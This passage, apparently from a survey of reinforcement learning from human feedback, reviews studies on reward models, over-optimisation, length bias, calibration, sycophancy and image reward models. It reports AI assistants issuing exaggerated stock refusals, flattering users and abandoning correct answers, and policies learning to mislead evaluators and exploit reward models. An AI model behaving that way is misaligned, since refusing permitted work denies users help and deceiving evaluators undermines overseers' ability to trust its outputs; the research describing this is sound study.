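Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, found no such tax on its larger models. RLHF lowered the scores of its small models, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The two companies used mostly different tests, and Anthropic's did not include SQuADv2, DROP or translation, on which InstructGPT's scores fell most.

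### Helpful or harmless

Bai and colleagues set out to train one assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chatted about any task they liked with a 52-billion-parameter model, which gave two replies at each turn. In one version of the job, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The two versions produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

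Anthropic's researchers let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected workers by the quality of their writing rather than by checking their choices. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers were not expected to check facts, and often preferred replies with broken web links. The reward model also had trouble with confident errors. In its worst mistake on one test, it strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to an honest "I don't know".

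The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Reward models could learn both from mixed data, and larger ones did so better. Giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

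Reinforcement learning brought back the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A short refusal earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn, whereas being helpful takes many skills. The data made the problem worse because red-teaming crowdworkers always chose the more harmful reply. Their conversations became steadily more harmful, so the data contained many replies to avoid but few good answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining the problem and trying to change the other person's mind. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have people choose the better reply instead.

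### Rules and separate reward models

DeepMind tried to make human judgments more precise. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a research system with 70 billion parameters that could look up evidence with Google Search. DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A participant received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and judged whether it had. A rule model learned to estimate the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule, while a separate reward model learned which replies people preferred. Sparrow's training reward added the preference score to the average rule score, after putting both on a common scale.

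Raters were more consistent when asked specific questions. When two people rated the same dialogue, their agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.53 if they judged whether specific rules were broken and 0.37 if they judged whether anything harmful had been said. The rule model also needed less data than a general harm classifier to reach the same accuracy. However, in at least 19 of 566 dialogues, participants who tried to provoke harm of any kind elicited some that no specific rule covered.

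Training on preferences alone made Sparrow more popular with raters but also more likely to break rules, a conflict Anthropic had also met. With both rewards, and with the best of eight candidate replies selected each time, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of attempts to make it do so. It remained weak on some rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice, partly because Glaese and colleagues, to protect participants, had collected less data on distressing subjects.

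The rules also missed faults that show up only across many replies, since each reply might look acceptable to a rater who saw it alone. On questions whose correct answer was "I don't know", a measure of reliance on stereotypes rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning (0 means no lean either way). Much of the increase seems to have come from the model giving that answer less often.

Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a chat model that it released for anyone to download. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two reward models learned mainly from more than 1.4 million comparisons by Meta's own raters. The policy's reward came from the safety model if the prompt was likely to draw out unsafe answers or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. A clearly unsafe answer therefore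 could not make up for its low safety score by being helpful.

The accuracy figures only partly support the split. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of raters' choices and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on the safety test, where the safety model predicted 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The averages are low because many pairs of answers were nearly equal in quality. When raters had marked one answer as significantly better, the safety model predicted their choice 94.3% of the time on the safety test.

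Meta also used the strength of raters' preferences, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores. Raters marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the loss subtracted a margin $m$ that was larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. The gap between the scores then reflects how much better an answer is, as well as how reliably people choose it. According to Touvron and colleagues, the margin helped the helpfulness model most on pairs that differed clearly.

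### New comparisons every week

To measure over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on the first model's scores and used the second model as a check. The two models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave increasingly higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors particular to the first model. This test misses errors that both models share.

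They also noticed that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This makes sense for small changes to a policy, because reward grows in proportion to the change and the divergence grows with its square. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

To keep the reward model up to date, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week for roughly five weeks. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so Anthropic used several versions at once. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included the later rounds. The judgments also got harder, and the final reward model predicted 74% of choices between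 the earliest models' answers but only 67% of those between the newest models' answers.

Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. The first few used rejection sampling, a simpler method than PPO. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate it. Only the largest model generated answers this way, and the smaller ones were trained on the selected answers. The third version became worse at writing rhymes, apparently because it was trained only on the second version's outputs. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this. Meta later added PPO.

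Meta also shifted more of its raters' time from writing demonstrations to comparing answers. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after its researchers compared 180 human-written examples with the model's own answers and found that the model's were often just as good.

### AI feedback replaces harm labels

Having people judge harm is slow and exposes them to unpleasant material. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, was the first large-scale attempt to have a model make these judgments instead. The researchers started with an assistant trained by RLHF only to be helpful, and they kept human comparisons for helpfulness. For harm, they wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

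In the first stage, the researchers gave the assistant a provocative prompt, then prompted it to criticise its answer in light of one of the principles and write a better one. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the revised answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model chose the one that better fitted a given principle. These choices replaced human harm labels and numbered about 183,000, more than four times as many as the human comparisons for harm in Anthropic's earlier study. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as before.

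Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human harm labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive, and tended to explain its objections where the earlier assistant had simply refused. Training for too long produced a new stock response, in which the model assured users that they were valued and cared for. People still had a great deal of influence, but through a list of principles that a few researchers had written rather than through tens of thousands of separate choices.

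### What the first chat products disclosed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had trained the model with the InstructGPT method, adapted for conversation. Human trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI didn't say how many trainers took part or how many comparisons they made. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT? (2024)* describes the race among companies and research laboratories that followed the release.

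GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that it had used RLHF but withheld details of the data and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose one form of AI feedback, in which GPT-4 itself classified answers to sensitive prompts. The classifications, such as a refusal in the desired style or disallowed content, contributed to the reward. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after, so the base model already had most of the ability those exams measure.

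Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 lists RLHF and Constitutional AI among the model's training methods. Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models describes supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and RLHF. The developers of all four products have confirmed that they used human feedback, but none has published enough to reproduce the training or measure how much each stage contributed. Touvron and colleagues gave this lack of openness as a reason for describing Llama 2's training at length.

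### Assistants that read images

Assistants that accept images as well as text, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, may also describe things that are not in the picture, often because those things usually appear in similar scenes. For example, a model trained on many pictures of kitchens may mention a kettle where there is none.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used human feedback to reduce invented content in LLaVA, an open assistant that combines an image reader with a language model. Raters compared 10,000 pairs of answers and marked which one contained more invented content. A reward model that misjudges the image can miss the assistant's inventions, so the researchers also gave it written captions or correct answers to check against. The resulting model, LLaVA-RLHF, scored 60% higher than the baselines on a new test of invented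 content, though the test had only 96 questions and GPT-4 graded the answers.

A comparison of whole answers doesn't show which words were wrong. For *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues had people correct the false parts of an answer and leave the rest alone. Each original and its correction formed a pair for a variant of DPO, which gave the changed words more weight when computing the probability of an answer:

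$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{changed}} \log p(y_i)\Big]$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability of each token given the image, the question and the preceding text, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and $N$ is the weighted number of tokens. If a description of a kitchen is accurate except for one imaginary kettle, most of the training signal applies to the words about the kettle.

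With about 1,400 corrected answers, this method reduced the base model's rate of invented content by 34.8%. It also did better than LLaVA-RLHF, which used about seven times as many human judgments. But the two projects started from different base models, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from using corrections instead of choices between whole answers. Both were research demonstrations, and neither OpenAI nor Google had said whether its image-reading assistants learned from such corrections.

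## Side effects found in chat models, 2022–2024

Developers had noticed several side effects of human-feedback training before chat assistants became popular. Summaries got worse when training went too far, answers grew longer, and assistants relied on stock phrases. From 2022, researchers ran experiments to measure such effects and trace their causes. The causes are hard to trace because a released assistant has gone through several kinds of training, so a fault may come from the base model, from supervised fine-tuning, from the raters' choices, or from the optimiser exploiting those choices.

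### How far optimisation can go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters, because precisely measuring the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues had found would take a huge number of human judgments. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

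They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how much early optimisation helps and $b$ sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and declines more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

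Larger reward models gave better gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, only $b$ changed with the reward model's size, and it changed smoothly enough to predict the peak gold score. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

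Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. In their experiment, the penalty worked like stopping early, which is less than its usual justification suggests. They warned that the result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score, so the gold score keeps rising. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as badly misjudging unusual outputs like answer C in the salt example. The gold reward was itself a model, so the experiment could not detect mistakes that the gold model shared with people or with the proxies.

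DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combined the amount of data and the amount of optimisation in one formula, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Performance grows roughly as

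$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once $K$ passes a level set by $\log M$, moving further from the reference brings nothing. Collecting more comparisons raises that level very slowly. If the formula held exactly, doubling the best gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion.

### Longer answers

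Length is the simplest thing a reward model can overvalue. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes from a technical question-and-answer site, and RLCD contains pairs of replies from a model that was told to write a better one and a worse one.

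To separate length from quality, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content altogether:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length somewhat above the SFT model's average. Simulated raters, built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the SFT model's answers.

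| Preferences | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate over SFT | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The simulated raters may favor long answers, but that does not fully explain the last column. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. That policy did worse without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with useful description.

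Changes to PPO could shorten the answers. Tripling the KL penalty, for example, cut the WebGPT average from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation vanished, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The original reward model had apparently learned little besides length. Larger reward models with better data may learn more, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to commercial assistants. WebGPT is also the only one of the three datasets in which people were asked to compare answers.

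### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing OpenAI's work on GPT-4, reports that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, but *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the model's score rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and falling from 90.9% to 84.1% on the SAT writing test.

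The penalised objective from the first section suggests why confidence would rise. Suppose a model gives an answer 60% probability and is right 60% of the time on such questions. If the reward for that answer is 1 point higher than for the alternative and $\beta = 0.5$, training raises its probability to 92%, although such answers are still right only 60% of the time.

Some of this damage is easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick experiment on a helpful and harmless assistant trained by Anthropic's method. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on several tests. In the example, this would lower 92% to 72%. RLHF had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence while leaving much of the information behind it intact. Heavier training might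 do damage that rescaling the scores by a single number can't fix.

SFT is responsible for part of the loss of calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration and that three subsequent rounds of RLHF did no significant further damage. But preference training can also make models more confident. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between each model's top answer and its second. Across five families of open models, post-training multiplied that margin by between 2 and 20, usually with only small changes in accuracy. In OLMo-2, the margin grew at every stage, from SFT to DPO to the released model.

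*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed that newer models trained with DPO were also poorly calibrated, and improved their calibration with further fine-tuning. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found another side effect in the chat version of Llama 2, which was more sensitive than its base model to how a question was worded.

### Convincing the evaluator

A confident, well-argued answer is also harder to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether PPO makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, which students of computing and engineering had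 ten minutes to test. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid evaluators more for accurate judgments.

After PPO, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though the outputs were hardly more correct. On the passage task, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on general chat preferences. In programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. On the passage task, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

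The programming reward explains the last result. Any program that passed the two simplest tests received the full reward, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. No one judged programs during training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. It cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the passage. The policy could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Fluri and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama model that could read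 it, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Their rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that such cuts are common in training software and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read it. The original result therefore remains relevant to tasks that raters cannot check, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF with adequate information makes models more misleading.

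### Agreeing with the user

Models can also win approval through sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with multiple-choice questions in which a user first stated a view, for example on politics or philosophy. According to Yao and colleagues, the tests showed that large pretrained models already agreed with the user and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

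The blogger nostalgebraist got a different result on OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, two base models agreed with the user about 54% of the time, barely more than chance. Only some later, instruction-tuned models clearly leaned towards agreement. The results may differ because Anthropic's starting model had already learned from sample conversations with a polite assistant, so it was not a pure base model.

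Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from stated opinions to more realistic requests. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback:

- The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They often abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
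- A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4.
- When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its first assistant. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

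$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

$\phi_i$ is $+1$ if reply A shows feature $i$ more than reply B does, $-1$ if less, and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

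However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded users' claims as well as the replies. They used the same Anthropic data, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of judgments from five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
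|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The differences suggest that sycophancy in preference data depends a good deal on who judges and what they are asked to do. An AI model did the grading and matched human labels in about 92% of checks.

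Raters may also fail to recognise a false answer. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies endorsing them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments, scored the persuasive falsehood above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Because the falsehoods were selected from so many attempts, ordinary sycophantic answers would be less persuasive.

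### From a slight preference to a strong tendency

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a policy optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used earlier for the penalised objective, the change in the rate of endorsement is

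$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

If endorsing answers tend to have larger reward weights than corrections, the covariance is positive and sycophancy rises. Otherwise, sycophancy falls or stays the same.

Suppose the reference model endorses a false claim 20% of the time, and raters choose the endorsement over the correction 56% of the time. That 56% preference is about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, and it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If all endorsements score the same and all corrections score the same, training raises the rate of endorsement to 29% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 74% with $\beta = 0.1$. If raters had instead chosen the correction 56% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would have lowered the rate to 2%. Training cannot strengthen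 a tendency that the reference model lacks entirely.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward gap depends on how often raters choose each response, as well as which one they usually choose, because each gap is the log-odds of the choice. If raters choose the endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average reward still favours correction. With strong optimisation, however, a few endorsements with exceptionally high scores can matter more than the higher average reward for corrections.

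Shapira and colleagues checked the theory with public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-reward answer from several written by an SFT model, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on those prompts and fell on the others. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed results for Claude 2. Selecting the best of 32 answers with its reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but biased feedback and repeated errors both increased during its reinforcement learning.

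The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.24 would cancel the effect exactly. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size changes the policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Developers would need a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit that detector's mistakes too.

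### What each stage adds

Some sycophancy appears without any preference training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Google model repeated users' opinions 26% more often after instruction tuning, which uses example answers. Further fine-tuning on artificial examples, in which a statement's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, reduced the tendency. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

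Yao and colleagues tracked the behaviour from base model to release in 13 versions of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured how far a claim such as "I think the answer is B" shifted the probability of B. Every base model moved towards the claim, and nearly always favoured the same sources as its finished version, such as a professor over an unreliable stranger. Part of the shift came from suggestion, since merely mentioning B also made it more likely.

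The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. After a model answered correctly, the researchers objected without offering a reason or an alternative answer. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had started out equally certain. The change was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo-2 it grew through SFT, DPO and the final stage. Preference training therefore has no fixed effect on this behaviour, which seems to depend more on the details of the data and method.

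These measurements also show how overconfidence can hide sycophancy. A model that gives its own answer a larger lead in probability changes that answer less often, even if the user's claim shifts its probabilities just as much. Counting changed answers can therefore make a more confident model look less sycophantic. The tests covered only single-letter answers and one round of objection, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

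Two studies also found precursors of sycophancy in base models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located components in Llama 3.1 that carry a user's opinion into the answer. After instruction tuning, the ten strongest components in one group had more than twice the effect. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models other than Qwen almost never adopted a wrong answer suggested by the prompt. Base models already had a faint internal signal linked to such errors, and post-training made it three to five times stronger.

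Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubric rewards that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they chose as likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played down the same values. In a separate test of 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training. Users' ratings can also add to the problem, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

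## Image generators trained on human votes, 2023–2024

By 2023, text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion could turn a written prompt into a detailed picture, but often not the one the user wanted. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) listed the usual faults: the wrong number of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. The reasons for training on human choices were much the same as for text.

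Existing automatic measures matched human preferences poorly. The most common one, Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs, without using the prompts. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by hand, the FID ranking had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison of nine models and found a correlation of −0.90, so people generally liked the models with better FID scores less.

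Reward models carried over from text to images with few changes. Training the generator was harder because PPO and DPO both use the probability of the model's output, which is very hard to compute for a finished image.

### Three collections of votes

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the images generated from them. Paid annotators rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for that prompt. Over two months, they produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts. Two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of image pairs, and two researchers on 71.2%.

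Kirstain and colleagues built a free web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. Users therefore judged images they had requested themselves. The published experiments used the resulting dataset, Pick-a-Pic, which had 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The researchers banned people who voted unreasonably fast, but they had little control over what users typed, and more than a third of the examples came from prompts that appeared more than 50 times. The researchers gave these repeated prompts less weight in training.

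Earlier collections of images came mostly from Stable Diffusion and its variants. To get a wider range, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, gathered 433,760 images from nine generators and a set of real photographs. Their 57 paid contractors made 798,090 choices between pairs of images. That total overstates the number of separate judgments, because one person's ranking of four images counts as six choices. About 645,000 of the choices come from some 107,500 such rankings. Many prompts came from DiffusionDB, where 15% of prompts named the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% included the word "artstation", after a website for artists. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite these prompts as plain sentences so that annotators would not have to judge a picture against a string of contradictory style words.

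All three groups trained their reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss or an equivalent. They started from models that already connected pictures with text. PickScore, the reward model from Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2, the one from Human Preference Score v2, are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which converts a text and an image into two lists of numbers that are similar when the text describes the image. The score is

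$$r(c,x) = \tau\; E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is the image, $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ are the two conversions, and $\tau$ is a learned scale. For a tie, PickScore's training target was a 50% chance for each image.

The table shows how often each scorer agreed with human choices. The aesthetics predictor is an older model that rates how attractive an image is without using the prompt. Random guessing would score 50% on two of the tests and 56.8% on the Pick-a-Pic test, which gives credit for ties.

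| Scorer | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 62.9% | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | – | 83.3% |
| One person | 65.3% | 68.0% | 78.1% |

The 83.3% is high in large part because many of the comparisons in the HPS v2 test were easy. People agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a weaker model, but only 65.2% when comparing images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Even the aesthetics predictor, which ignores the prompt, reached 76.8%. Reinforcement learning compares images from a single generator, which is closer to the harder comparison between two versions of Stable Diffusion.

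PickScore scored 70.5% and people scored 68.0%, so Kirstain and colleagues called its performance "superhuman." The people were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger had in mind, and chance could produce a gap of this size on a test of 500 examples. PickScore also sometimes chose the prettier image over the one that matched the prompt better. Researchers still use the dataset, partly because it records which anonymous user cast each vote. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to model the individual tastes of the dataset's 631 most active voters.

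Best-of-$n$ sampling also works for images. Raters preferred PickScore's selections to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. However, this method requires generating many images to show one, so researchers also looked for ways to train the generator itself.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise:

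$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is an image $x_0$ after the addition of noise $\epsilon$, the step number $t$ sets how much noise there is, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and removes a little at each step, often over 40 or 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network then expands into pixels. In the usual random form of the process, each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$:

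$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

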